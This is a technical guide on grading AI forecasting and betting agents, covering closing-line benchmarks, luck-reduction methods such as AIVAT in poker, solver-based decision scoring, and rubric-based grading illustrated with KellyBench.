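Elaad, Reade and Singleton (2020), in *Information, prices and efficiency in an online betting market*, tested whether the odds on 16,407 English soccer matches erred in a way that depended on the type of result or how likely it was, and found no significant bias. The disagreement with Hegarty and Whelan is smaller than it seems. The bias that Hegarty and Whelan found corresponds to a slope of roughly 0.02 in this test, and the standard error of the Premier League estimate is almost 0.04, so the test would usually miss a bias of that size. A developer who finds no significant bias should therefore check how large a bias the data could have revealed.

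Elaad and colleagues also found that rivals' odds helped predict a bookmaker's errors for 12 of the 13 bookmakers they tested. This is a reason to combine several bookmakers' prices, but the benefit is tiny, because the rivals' odds explained at most 0.1% of the variation in any bookmaker's errors.

### Do price moves reverse?

CLV rewards an agent when the price moves in its favor, which makes sense only if the move reflects information. If bettors overreact, the price moves too far and the result tends to undo part of the move. To test this, compare what happened after the close with what happened before it:

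change from close to result = *b* × (change from open to close) + luck.

If the market responds correctly to news, *b* is 0, because nobody can predict the error in the closing price from the earlier move. If the moves are pure noise, *b* is −1.

Moskowitz ran this test on 117,442 betting contracts from American basketball, football, baseball and hockey. For bets on the point spread and on total points, *b* was about −0.5, so the game results reversed about half of the average move. This was partly because bettors favored teams on a good run and, to a lesser extent, teams that looked cheap given their longer record. The results completely reversed the moves these habits caused. The effect was too small to profit from after the bookmaker's margin, which helps explain why nobody had corrected it.

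If *b* is −0.5, the truth lies, on average, halfway between the opening and closing prices, so the two are equally accurate. The closing price is more accurate only if *b* is above −0.5. An agent that took a fair opening price and then saw the market move 5% in its favor would have a real edge of about 2.5%. If the move came from backing teams on winning streaks before the crowd did, the agent's edge would be about zero.

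Moskowitz's estimate is hard to reconcile with Miller and Rapach's finding that football prices became more informative during the week. Errors in the data may explain some of the difference. The closing price is the end of one change and the start of the next, so an error in it pushes the two changes in opposite directions, which looks like a reversal. A developer can avoid this by using one bookmaker's closing price for the first change and another's for the second.

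A developer can also test whether later prices are better by scoring the prices at several times before the same games. Simon (2024) did this in *Inefficient Forecasts at the Sportsbook*, using every price change at four bookmakers for 3,681 Major League Baseball games. The prices were mostly reliable forecasts, though they tended to move too far and then back. For day games on weekends, the prices at the start were significantly worse than those from 90 minutes earlier, perhaps because casual bettors place more of the late bets on weekend afternoons. A developer grading bets on those games should use the earlier price if the pattern also holds in more recent seasons.

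### Has the benchmark gotten worse?

A benchmark that passed these tests five years ago may have deteriorated since. In Networked's simulation using Pinnacle's closing odds as the benchmark, the 6,806 bets from the 2023/24 season onward had an expected profit of 4.2% but made only 1.9%. Networked concludes that Pinnacle's closing odds no longer predict results reliably, but acknowledges that luck could explain the shortfall. Another possible explanation is that people who bet on price differences between bookmakers push Pinnacle's odds in the wrong direction.

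Luck is a good enough explanation. Soccer bets are often at long odds, and at fair odds *d* the standard deviation of profit is √(*d* − 1). That gives 1.5 at odds of 3.25 and 2 at odds of 5.00. The standard error over 6,806 bets is therefore between

1.5/√6,806 = 1.8 points and 2/√6,806 = 2.4 points.

The shortfall is 2.3 points, or about one standard error. A benchmark that had not changed would fall short by at least this much in 10% to 17% of samples. The evidence is also weaker because Networked chose the starting season after seeing on a chart where the profits fell behind.

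The rest of the data supports the same conclusion. Excluding the recent bets from the full record leaves about 16,600 earlier ones, with an expected profit of 4.3% and an actual profit of 4.2%. The benchmark therefore predicted profit very closely before 2023, but the difference between the two periods is also less than one standard error. Networked found a gap in the other direction in three lower English divisions, where the expected profit was 4.0% and the actual profit was 7.5%. That gap is again only a little over one standard error.

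None of this shows that Pinnacle is as good as it was. At about 3,000 bets a year, confirming a shortfall of 2.3 points would take seven or eight years, even at the lax standard of *z* = 2. Testing a benchmark by profit is as slow as testing an agent that way. The developer can get an answer faster by scoring Pinnacle and a rival benchmark, such as a betting exchange, on every match. Both scores depend on the same results, so most of the luck cancels when the developer subtracts one from the other. If Pinnacle's lead shrinks from season to season, it is getting worse relative to the rival.

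### Is it still better than the agent?

Bookmakers used to be clearly better than language models at forecasting sports. By the 2026 World Cup, the difference was too small to measure over one tournament. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) compared four models with betting odds on all 104 matches. The market had a Brier score of 0.4688 (lower is better), and the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, had 0.4705. Two of the models beat the market on log loss, another common measure. Schröder and colleagues found Gemini 3.1 Pro slightly ahead of the market on the Brier score, 0.497 to 0.498.

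Differences of 0.001 or 0.002 over 104 matches are too small to distinguish from chance. If a model's score and the market's typically differ by 0.1 on a single match, the standard error of the average difference is about 0.01. Confirming a true difference of 0.002 would take around 10,000 matches.

The market's score is more puzzling. Both studies used the same formula on the same tournament, yet the market scored 0.469 in one and 0.498 in the other. That gap is more than ten times the gap between market and model, and it must come from differences in the odds or the recorded results. The odds did differ. Schröder and colleagues compared closing odds with forecasts made two hours before kickoff. Ding and colleagues collected forecasts about 24 hours before each match. For the knockout rounds they used opening odds, which reflect less information than closing odds. It is unclear whether this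 explains the whole gap. A developer should check such details before concluding that an agent performs as well as its benchmark.

A close score can also mean the agent is copying the market. The models in Ding and colleagues' study could search the web, and their probabilities for a win by the first-listed team correlated with the market's at 0.97 to 0.99. An agent that repeats the odds will be as accurate as the market but will never find a good bet. Cases where the agent and the market disagree are more informative. Three of the four models lost between 12% and 24% on bets against the market's favorite. The fourth made 33%, but on only five bets. All of these samples are small, so they are only weak evidence in the market's favor.

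A third study, *Information Specialization and Constrained Synthesis in Multi-Agent LLM Forecasting* (2026), looked at exact scores in 56 World Cup matches. Its news-reading agent and the betting market each had the actual score among their top three guesses 23 times. The market did better when only the top guess counted.

Results outside sports are mixed. In *ForecastGym*, the market scored 0.176, well ahead of the best single model's 0.217 (lower is better). In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, six models that could look up information finished between 1.8 points below and 2.7 points above the market on the paper's accuracy scale. Without lookup, every model did worse than the market. Whether an agent beats the market therefore depends on the questions and on the agent's tools, so a developer has to repeat the test for each new agent.

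Expert panels have lost most of their lead over AI forecasters. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared ten professional forecasters from Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI forecasters. The professionals won by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026, and the last difference is far from significant. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that the Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion about its own benchmark in July. Four of Wilson's ten professionals still beat every AI system, so a small panel with a proven record is a better benchmark than a large one.

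Some AI forecasters may already be better than the markets they trade in. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Alexander reports a startup founder's claim that his system turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. Alexander believes such stories, but they are poor evidence because founders whose systems lost money have little reason to mention it.

A benchmark is still useful once the agent becomes as accurate as it is, but it starts to undervalue the agent's bets. Suppose the agent and the market are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated. If the agent gives a team a 56% chance of winning and the market closes at 50%, the best estimate is 53%, halfway between the two. A bet at decimal odds of 2.00 then has a CLV of zero but a real edge of 6%.

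### What the benchmark can't see

In the extreme case, the agent has information that never reaches the market price. Suppose it can tell that certain teams have a 55% chance of winning when the market opens and closes at 50%. At odds of 2.00, its edge is 10% and its CLV is zero, however many bets it makes. This skill shows up only in results, and detecting it at *z* = 3 takes about 900 bets.

The problem is worse when a developer records an agent's bets without placing them. Unplaced bets can't move the market price, so an agent with original information may look unskilled throughout the test.

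An agent can have original information even when it is less accurate than the market overall. *Beating the market with a bad predictive model* (Hubáček and Šír, 2020) shows that bettors can profit even when they are much less accurate than the bookmaker. In one example, a team's true chance of winning is 60%, the bookmaker estimates 50% and the bettor estimates 90%. The bettor's error is three times as large, but backing the team at odds of 2.00 still returns 20% on average, because the bettor only has to be on the correct side of the price.

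Hubáček and Šír also tested the idea on 9,093 NBA games. They trained a model to predict winners while penalizing it for agreeing with the bookmaker. At the best setting, it picked the winner in 67.2% of games, while the bookmaker's favorites won about 69%. It still made a 1.7% profit when a formula chose the stakes to balance return against risk. The odds for the 2010 to 2014 seasons were Pinnacle's closing odds, so every bet in those seasons had a negative CLV, by roughly the bookmaker's margin.

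The example proves the logic, but the NBA result is less convincing. With equal stakes, the model lost money at every setting. The reported error of 0.14 points comes from retraining the model ten times on the same games, so it leaves out the luck in the games. Even if the model had bet on all 9,093 games at even money, that luck would add an error of about 1 point.

A more direct test asks whether the agent's disagreements with the closing price predict results:

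result − closing probability = *k* × (agent's probability − closing probability) + luck.

Here the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. If *k* is 0, the agent adds nothing to the market. If *k* is 1, the agent's forecasts need no correction from the market at all. In the example from Hubáček and Šír, the market is 10 points too low and the bettor disagrees by 40 points, so *k* is 0.25. The test uses every forecast, including those for matches on which the agent did not bet. If the agent typically disagrees with the market by 5 points, detecting a *k* of 0.25 at *z* = 2 takes

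(2 × 0.5 / (0.05 × 0.25))² = 6,400 forecasts.

*ForecastGym* includes a simpler version, which mixes the models' average forecast with the market price. The mixture scored 0.189 with equal weights and 0.179 with 80% of the weight on the market, which was still slightly worse than the market alone. The models' forecasts apparently added little information to the market price. When an agent's forecasts add more, the grader can add *k* times the disagreement to the closing probability and use the sum as the benchmark, as long as *k* comes from earlier forecasts.

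### Checklist

- Write down the benchmark, the bookmakers or experts behind it and the time of the price before looking at any grades.
- Keep every decision in the record, including those where later news removed the closing price.
- Make sure the agent's own bets can't move the benchmark.
- Check calibration separately for longshots, favorites and each type of bet.
- Test whether price moves reverse, and whether an earlier price is more accurate than the last one.
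- Compare the benchmark with a rival every season, and work out how large a decline the data could reveal.
- For each new agent, test whether its disagreements with the benchmark predict results. If they do, correct the benchmark or give results more weight.

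## Removing luck from results when the chances are known

A benchmark such as the closing price replaces the result of a decision, so an error in the benchmark becomes an error in the grade. Other methods keep the result and subtract the luck from it. They work only when the chances are known, such as the chance of drawing each card from a shuffled deck, but their grades are right on average even if the evaluator's other estimates are poor. Researchers developed these methods mainly for poker, where a match between strong players can take weeks to produce a clear winner.

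### Correcting a single hand

Suppose two players have put all their chips into a pot of 100 with one card to come, and one of them has an 80% chance of winning. That player will get 100 or nothing. The average is 80 and the standard deviation is 40, all of it due to the last card.

The evaluator can remove part of this luck with a control variate, a quantity with a known average of zero that cancels some of the luck when added to the result. After each chance event, the evaluator adds the expected value just before it and subtracts the estimated value just after it. The estimates can be wrong. Suppose the evaluator values the player's position at 60 after a win and 10 after a loss, although the true values are 100 and 0. The expected value before the card is then 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 10 = 50, and the adjusted results are:

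- after a win, 100 + 50 − 60 = 90
- after a loss, 0 + 50 − 10 = 40.

The average is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = 80, as before. But the two results are now 50 apart instead of 100, so the standard deviation falls from 40 to 20. Because the number of hands needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, the evaluator needs a quarter as many hands.

The average stays the same because the correction is −10 after a win and +40 after a loss, and 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 40 = 0. The corrections also average zero with any other pair of estimates. With the true values of 100 and 0, both adjusted results are 80, so no luck remains. With absurd values of 0 after a win and 100 after a loss, the adjusted results are 120 and −80. They still average 80, but their standard deviation is also 80, twice that of the unadjusted results. Poor estimates therefore make the grade less precise but not wrong on average.

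If a benchmark replaces the result and wrongly puts the chance of winning at 75%, the player's grade stays at 75 however many hands they play. Closing line value (CLV) has the same weakness.

How much luck a control variate removes depends on how closely the estimate follows the result. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, give the standard formula. If *r* is the correlation between the two, and the evaluator scales the correction as well as possible, then

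remaining variance = (1 − *r*²) × original variance.

If an estimate of luck has a correlation of 0.95 with the results in a card game, subtracting it leaves about 10% of the variance, so the same precision takes about a tenth as many hands. Reinforcement learning uses the same idea in what are called baselines.

### Correcting for cards and choices

In 2015, four professional poker players played 80,000 hands over seven days against Claudico, a leading program for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. In this game, each player has two private cards, five public cards appear over four rounds of betting, and players can bet any number of their chips. Claudico lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets). Professionals consider that margin huge, but the result was only borderline statistically significant.

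Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *AIVAT*, cite this match as a reason to develop a better method. Their own simulations show why so many hands settled so little. The standard deviation of a single hand was about 13 big blinds. If the Claudico match was similar, its standard error was

13/√80,000 = 0.046 big blinds per hand,

or 4.6 per 100 hands. A margin of 9 is only about two standard errors.

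Earlier methods removed some of the luck. DIVAT and its successor MIVAT correct for the cards, much as in the example of the pot of 100. DIVAT needs a strategy for every player to produce its estimates, while MIVAT accepts estimates from any source. Another method, imaginary observations, relies on opponents being unable to see a player's private cards. An evaluator who knows the player's strategy can work out which other hands the player might have bet the same way. The opponent would have acted identically against all of those hands, so the evaluator can average the result over them.

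These methods leave out most of the luck in the players' own choices. Good poker players act partly at random, because a player who bluffs predictably is easy to beat. Suppose a program bluffs 30% of the time in one position and otherwise checks. Given the opponent's actual cards, the evaluator estimates that bluffing was worth 5 chips and checking was worth 1. The expected value before the choice is 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.2 chips. If the program bluffed, it was lucky, and the correction is 2.2 − 5 = −2.8. If it checked, the correction is 2.2 − 1 = +1.2.

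AIVAT (action-informed value assessment tool) adds these corrections for every player whose strategy the evaluator knows. It combines them with the averaging over imaginary hands and MIVAT's corrections for the cards.

The proof that AIVAT is unbiased generalizes the arithmetic of the single pot. At each point where the evaluator knows the probabilities, the correction is the average estimate over everything that could have happened, minus the estimate for what did happen. The second estimate equals the first on average, so the correction averages zero. The sum of the corrections also averages zero, however many there are and however bad the estimates. AIVAT makes no corrections at the opponent's decisions, so the evaluator doesn't need to know the opponent's strategy.

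Burch and colleagues point out that this prevents a player from looking better by tailoring its play to the estimator. For any strategy, the average adjusted result equals the average number of chips the player really wins, so the player can raise its average adjusted result only by winning more chips on average. By contrast, a bettor graded against a faulty closing price can improve their grade by looking for the faults.

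The guarantee holds only if the evaluator knows the strategy the program plays. If the program in the example actually bluffs half the time, the average correction is 0.5 × (−2.8) + 0.5 × 1.2 = −0.8, so its grade will be, on average, 0.8 chips too low each time it reaches that position.

Burch and colleagues first tested AIVAT on Leduc hold'em, a tiny form of poker that researchers use for experiments. With near-perfect estimates and one player's strategy known, AIVAT cut the standard deviation by 99.8%. Correcting for the cards alone cut it by 34%. When one player called or raised at random, the estimates fit less well and the reduction was between 48% and 75%.

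The estimates for full-size poker came from a drastically simplified version of the game that did not distinguish between most card situations. Over a million hands, correcting for the cards cut the standard deviation by 18%, correcting for the cards and adding imaginary hands cut it by about 39%, and AIVAT cut it by 68%. Because AIVAT's standard deviation was about a third of the original, it needed only about a tenth as many hands, so 8,000 hands would have given as much evidence about Claudico as the 80,000 did. With AIVAT and all 80,000 hands, a margin of 9 big blinds would have been about six standard errors from zero.

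### Fixing the estimates and the stopping rule in advance

AIVAT can reverse the apparent result of a match. The poker program Pluribus played 10,000 hands against professionals and lost 7 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 8.8. AIVAT's corrections changed this to a win of 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5. A correction that can turn a loss into a win has to be trustworthy, and Kim and Sandholm show how someone could abuse AIVAT.

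The proof assumes that the estimates do not depend on what happened. Suppose an evaluator who wants to flatter the player in the pot of 100 chooses the estimates after seeing the last card. If the player won, the evaluator picks 0 for a win and 100 for a loss, which gives an adjusted result of 120. If the player lost, the evaluator picks 100 for a win and 0 for a loss, which gives 80. The average is 0.8 × 120 + 0.2 × 80 = 112, although the hand was worth 80.

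Kim and Sandholm did something similar with the real Pluribus hands. They first adjusted the estimates to minimize variance, a reasonable-sounding goal, and all 14 players, including Pluribus, appeared to have won more than 200 big blinds per 100 hands. Poker players regard 10 as immense, and the 14 can't all have won, since every chip one player gains comes from another. Kim and Sandholm then tuned the estimates for each player separately and "proved", with overwhelming statistical significance, that every player had won and also that every player had lost. They stress that the published Pluribus result was correct, and they advise deciding how to calculate the estimates before seeing the data.

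*AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) shows that a weaker rule is enough. The estimates can improve during a match, as long as those for each hand are based only on earlier hands. In simulations where the initial estimates were based on the wrong kind of opponent, updating them this way removed 77% to 79% of the extra variance this mistake caused.

They also found that an evaluator can get a false result from sound estimates by choosing when to stop. They took luck-adjusted results from 15 poker agents built on language models and shifted them so that the true average was zero. They then simulated 2,000 leaderboard entries. After every hand from the 30th onward, a monitor checked an ordinary 95% confidence interval and stopped as soon as the interval excluded zero. This produced a false claim in 61% of entries, typically after 59 hands.

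The simplest solution is to choose the number of hands in advance. Another is to use a confidence sequence, a wider interval designed to stay valid however often the evaluator checks the results. The practical version that Li and colleagues recommend gave a false alarm in 10.4% of entries over 5,000 hands, about twice the intended 5%, so a developer should test the method's error rate before relying on it.

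### Language models at poker

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) describes a public test, released in March, that applies AIVAT to language models. Each model plays 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI, a program that had beaten Slumbot, a former computer poker champion, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands. The test corrects for luck in the cards and in GTO Wizard AI's choices. It doesn't require the language model's strategy, which would be hard to obtain for a model that reasons at length before each action.

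The table shows some of the results in big blinds per 100 hands, with one standard deviation as the margin of error.

| Player | Chips won or lost | Adjusted for luck |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −26.3 | −16.0 ± 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | +29.1 | −17.8 ± 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +20.9 | −20.4 ± 4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.4 | −30.8 ± 2.3 |
| Folding whenever possible | −63.1 | −64.6 ± 1.7 |
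| GPT-4 | −173.1 | −136.2 ± 13.1 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 won chips against a superhuman poker opponent, and GPT-5.3 lost chips. After adjusting for luck, all three lost at similar rates, with GPT-5.3 losing slightly less than the other two. A strong professional wins about 5 big blinds per 100 hands against normal opposition, so a loss of 16 per 100 hands is heavy.

The adjusted scores clearly separate GPT-5.3 from Gemini 3.1 Pro, since the gap of 14.8 is almost four standard errors, but they can't rank the top three. The gap between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 is 1.8, with a standard error of 4.8. Confirming a gap that small at *z* = 2 would take about 140,000 hands from each model, and GPT-5.4 alone cost $1,915 for 5,000 hands. The paper's main results table also appears to give one standard deviation for the newer GPT models but a 95% margin, nearly twice as wide, for most of the others,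 so its error margins may not be directly comparable.

Provost and colleagues say that AIVAT needs ten times fewer hands, which is the figure from the original experiments, but the saving in this test may be larger. The match against Slumbot was apparently scored without a luck adjustment, and its margin of error was 4.1 after 150,000 hands. GPT-5.4's was 3.7 after only 5,000. In the 71,439 hands that Li and colleagues analyzed, AIVAT cut the variance by a median factor of 54 across the 15 agents, with a range from 24 to 86. The original experiments used very crude estimates, so better estimates probably explain most of the difference.

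*PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) reports newer scores from the same test, from April and May 2026. GPT-5.5 lost 13.2 big blinds per 100 hands (standard error 2.5), and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 17.0 (standard error 2.8). GPT-5.5 lost 5.7 when a program classified each situation and gave the model matching advice written by expert players. Always taking the first action the advice suggested, without any language model, also lost 13.2, so combining the advice with GPT-5.5 worked much better than using either alone.

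Even with all the luck removed, a score only measures play against one opponent. GTO Wizard AI plays close to an equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can beat on average, and does not adapt to its opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to choose each option a third of the time. Someone who always plays rock breaks even against it on average and would get a perfect score, but would lose every round to anyone who noticed. Provost and colleagues acknowledge that their test misses such mistakes. They think language models make many of them, because the models rarely vary their play with the same cards.

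### Scoring every decision

An adjusted win rate also doesn't show which decisions were bad. In small games, a solver can calculate a near-equilibrium strategy for every position, and the evaluator can grade each decision against it. *Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) did this with three open-weight language models of 12 to 14 billion parameters: Qwen2.5, OLMo 2 and Mistral Nemo.

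The three models played five games: two small forms of poker (Kuhn and Leduc), a bidding game called Goofspiel, Liar's Dice, and Dark Hex, a board game in which the opponent's moves are hidden. Each model faced four opponents in each game. The first bet at every opportunity, the second had learned by playing against itself, the third followed the solver's strategy, and the fourth was meant to calculate the best response to that strategy. The models made almost 1.2 million decisions without memory of earlier hands.

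At each decision, Kingston and colleagues asked the model for an action. In a separate request that did not show the action, they asked it to estimate the probability of each possible hidden card, bid or die. This gave them two main measures.

**Belief error** is the distance between the model's stated probabilities and the correct ones for an opponent who plays the solver's strategy. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences. Suppose the opponent holds either a king or a jack. If the correct chance of a king is 70% and the model says 45%, the model is off by 25 percentage points on each card, so its error is 0.25.

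The average errors of the three models were between 0.250 and 0.288, lower than the 0.34 to 0.35 that would come from giving every possibility the same probability. But a player who starts from the correct initial chances and never updates them in response to opponents' actions would have had a still lower average error, roughly 0.2.

**Belief–action consistency** is how often the model's action is the best one if its own stated belief is true. The solver calculates the value of each legal action under that belief, assuming both sides follow the solver's strategy for the rest of the game. The models scored between 0.390 and 0.528. Choosing at random would already have scored 0.361 to 0.376, because many positions have only two or three legal actions.

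The averages include many cases where a model did the same thing regardless of its situation. In cases where the model mostly responded to its situation, consistency was 0.19 above chance for Qwen and 0.17 above for Mistral, but 0.04 below for OLMo. OLMo may still act on its beliefs. The models were told to assume an unexploitable opponent when asked for a belief, but were given no description of the opponent when asked for an action, so their beliefs and actions may have been based on different opponents.

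A measure closer to ex ante quality is how often a model chose an action worth almost as much as the best one, according to the solver. Qwen did so 73% of the time, Mistral 68% and OLMo 57%. The rates varied by game, with OLMo's ranging from 83% in the two poker games to 21% in Goofspiel.

### When to withhold a score

A model that always gives the same answer can get a good score by accident. In Dark Hex, Qwen got a perfect score for gathering useful information, but it had only repeated one policy. Kingston and colleagues therefore set a rule for each combination of model, game and opponent that withholds belief scores a run can't support.

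1. They withhold the score if they can't calculate it properly, for example because there are fewer than 30 usable decisions or the stated probabilities don't match the possible hidden states.
2. They group decisions that offered the same legal actions and look for groups in which the correct belief changed. If the model gave the same action and the same belief throughout such a group, it fails the check and they withhold the score.
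3. They also withhold the score if they can't run this check because the model never saw two different situations.

Of 180 belief scores, 123 passed. The other 57 came from 19 combinations, all in Goofspiel and Dark Hex, and the reason is published for each. In 12 of these combinations, the design of the game and opponent meant that the model never saw a second situation, in 2 there was too little variety, and in 5 the model failed the check. Only those 5 failures are evidence about the model, because the runs for the other 14 were uninformative.

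The check needs repeating when the settings change. Kingston and colleagues' main runs always used each model's most likely reply, and the model's action never varied in 16 of the 46 combinations they could assess. With slightly random replies, that number fell to 5, while the main belief results barely changed.

Grading by solver also has the weakness of other benchmarks that replace the result, because playing more hands doesn't correct a poor reference. If an opponent bets at every opportunity, its bets carry no information about its cards. A model that correctly ignores these bets gets a lower belief score because the reference assumes an equilibrium opponent. A game can also have several equilibria, and the solver finds only one. Solver scores are more useful for finding where an agent goes wrong, but a developer who wants to know how much it wins against a particular opponent should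 use luck-adjusted results.

### Why this rarely works outside games

Both methods need the rules of a game. A solver needs a description of every legal action and its consequences. Even then, two-player no-limit poker is too large to solve exactly. AIVAT can handle larger games, but it still needs the correct probability of each event it corrects for. Outside games, these probabilities are usually unknown, such as the chance that an insurance claim will be expensive or that a customer will accept an offer.

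If the evaluator has to guess the chances, the adjusted results may no longer average to the correct value. Suppose the evaluator of the pot of 100 believes that the player's chance of winning is 75% when it is 80%, and again uses estimates of 60 for a win and 10 for a loss. The expected value before the card is then 47.5, and the adjusted results are 87.5 and 37.5, which average 77.5 instead of 80. More accurate estimates make this error larger. With the true values of 100 and 0, the adjusted result is 75 whether the player wins or loses, the same wrong grade that a benchmark of 75% would give.

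Developers can sometimes create known chances by randomizing something. Suppose a company assigns support requests to its AI agents at random from a pool that is half easy and half hard. It estimates that an agent resolves 90% of easy requests and 50% of hard ones, or 70% overall. The company would expect an agent that happened to receive 60% hard requests to resolve only 66%, so it adds 4 percentage points to that agent's success rate. This correction is right on average even if the estimates of 90% and 50% are wrong, provided the company fixed them beforehand and the assignment was truly random. It removes the luck in which requests the agent received, but not the luck in how each one turned out.

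## Grading decisions by rubric or judge when there is no price or solver

Most decisions that companies hand to AI agents, such as whether to flag an insurance claim as fraudulent or how to reply to an angry customer, have no market price to compare against and no solver that can calculate the best choice. A developer can still have a person or another AI model score each decision against a rubric, a list of written criteria. The scores can exclude the luck that affects results, but they are only as good as the criteria and the grader.

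### A grading procedure

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) had AI models bet through a simulated season of English Premier League soccer. On the opening day of one run, Claude Opus 4.6 could bet at odds of 8.00 on Burnley, a newly promoted team, against Manchester City, the reigning champions. A program Claude had written put Burnley's chance at 40.1%, which would mean an edge of 0.401 × 8.00 − 1, or 221%. Claude staked £17 of its £220 on Burnley and £11 on two other bets on the same match.

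If there were no market price to compare it with, a developer could grade the bet on Burnley in five steps:

1. Record the decision when the agent makes it, including what the agent knew, its options, its stated probabilities and its choice. An explanation written after the match may be tailored to the result.
2. Fix the criteria before seeing any results. One might ask whether the agent allowed for the lack of recent data on promoted teams. Another might ask whether it looked for a mistake when its estimate was three times the bookmaker's.
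3. Hide the outcome from the grader, along with anything that reveals it, such as the agent's bankroll on later days.
4. Have a second grader score a sample of the decisions without seeing the first grader's scores.
5. When enough outcomes are known, check whether decisions with higher scores turned out better on average.

Claude simply followed its program, so the bet fails both criteria. With the margin removed, the odds implied an 11.8% chance of a Burnley win and an edge of −5.5% on the bet, which confirms the grade. Burnley did not win, but the bet would have been just as poor if they had.

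### What to hide from the grader

Hiding everything that happened after a decision can make grading less accurate, because later events can show what the decision was for. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026), an AI judge scored 2,849 actions from 167 runs, seeing progressively more of what followed each action. One task was to put a heated mug in a cabinet. The judge gave low scores to some preparatory steps until it saw the later part of the run, which showed that the agent could not have heated the mug without them.

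Hindsight mostly helps when grading a decision about heating a mug, because chance plays little part in the result. After a bet or an insurance decision, it mostly shows whether the decision-maker was lucky. The developer can explain in the rubric how the task works without revealing how the particular case ended.

Telling the grader to ignore the outcome is weaker protection, since even people who think outcomes should not count are often swayed by them. In Nakayashiki's experiment with self-written lessons, such an instruction removed less than half of the effect. A neutral instruction, which was the same after success and failure and allowed the answer that nothing needed to change, worked better, reducing bad choices after an unlucky failure from 11.6% to 3.1%.

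### How far graders agree

For *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), two people graded 120 conversations from tau2-bench, a test in which AI agents handle requests from simulated airline and retail customers. The graders saw the company's policy, the conversation and any changes the agent made to the customer's records. They did not see which model was used, the test's stored correct answer or any automatic grader's verdict.

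The graders agreed 84.2% of the time on whether the agent had handled the request correctly, and 75.0% of the time on whether it was right to change the records or leave them alone. They agreed only 65.0% of the time on whether it had followed the policy. After they met to clarify that question and graded it again, agreement rose to 74.2%.

The improvement was an illusion. Both graders had started answering "yes" more often, and two people who usually say yes will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa is a measure that corrects for this:

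kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement on the policy question was about 62.8% in the second round, so kappa was (0.742 − 0.628) / (1 − 0.628), or 0.31, no better than before. Kappa for handling the request correctly was 0.69. When kappa is low, the developer should rewrite the criterion or split it into simpler questions before anyone grades thousands of decisions.

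The graders disagreed on at least one question in 62 of the 120 conversations, and settled these cases by discussion. The graders were Im and a colleague, so two strangers might have agreed less.

### KellyBench

In KellyBench, each of five models bet on the 2023/24 season five times, starting with £220. The models had match results going back to 1993 and detailed player statistics, and could write and run their own forecasting programs. On each of 120 matchdays, they saw the odds, placed at least one bet and then received the results.

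Closing line value (CLV) can't grade these bets because the models bet at closing odds. At the average margin of 5.3%, a bet's CLV is 1/1.053 − 1, or about −5%, no matter how good the model's reasoning is. The table shows the change in bankroll over the season and the average score on a strategy rubric.

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Bankrupt runs | Rubric score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
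| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 of 5 | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 of 5 | 26.5% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 of 5 | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 of 5 | 8.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 of 5 | 12.7% |

All five models lost money on average, and only three of the 25 runs made a profit. GPT-5.4's best run depended heavily on one bet. The model was staking 8% of its bankroll on each bet, and ten losses in a row had left it with about £108. It then put £8.64 on an outsider at odds of 10.00 and won. If that bet had lost and later stakes had shrunk in proportion, the run would have ended about 28% down instead of 34% up.

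A person with two years of experience building soccer models also played the season and made 5.1%, but from only 39 bets. By their own estimates, the strategy had a 38% chance of losing money.

Because results over one season are so noisy, Grady and colleagues also graded strategy. They consulted people who had worked at leading betting funds and wrote a rubric with 45 criteria and a maximum of 52 points. They published only four of the criteria, so that the test stays useful for longer:

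- whether the agent uses Kelly staking, a formula for sizing bets (1 point, or 2 for a more cautious version)
- whether its estimates of team strength change over time (up to 2 points, depending on the method)
- whether it treats promoted teams differently (1 point)
- whether it corrects for false positives, which become likely when it tests many ideas (1 point).

Claude's 26.5% is about 14 of the 52 points. The experienced human scored 73.1%, or 38 points.

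### Does the rubric predict results?

Runs with higher rubric scores tended to have higher returns, a correlation Grady and colleagues describe as moderate. About 8% of runs that scored 11 to 18 points went bankrupt, compared with about 55% of those that scored 0 to 5. When the researchers showed Claude the rubric, its score rose to 55.0% and its average return over three runs was −0.7%. Giving Claude more than 30 research papers instead did not improve either.

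The bankruptcy figures are weaker evidence than they look. The rubric gives points for careful staking, which makes bankruptcy less likely even for an agent that can't pick good bets. Also, five of the six bankruptcies came from the two models with the lowest average scores. The rubric may therefore have distinguished strong models from weak ones while doing little to identify which of a model's own runs had the better strategy.

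Some individual runs show the same pattern. Grady and colleagues describe one GPT-5.4 run as the model's most sophisticated, because it tracked four betting rules and switched to whichever was doing best. It lost 32.9%, the worst result of the five. Claude's most profitable run never updated its forecasting program during the season. Its initial test on past matches had shown a return of 9,858%, because the program already had the results of those matches.

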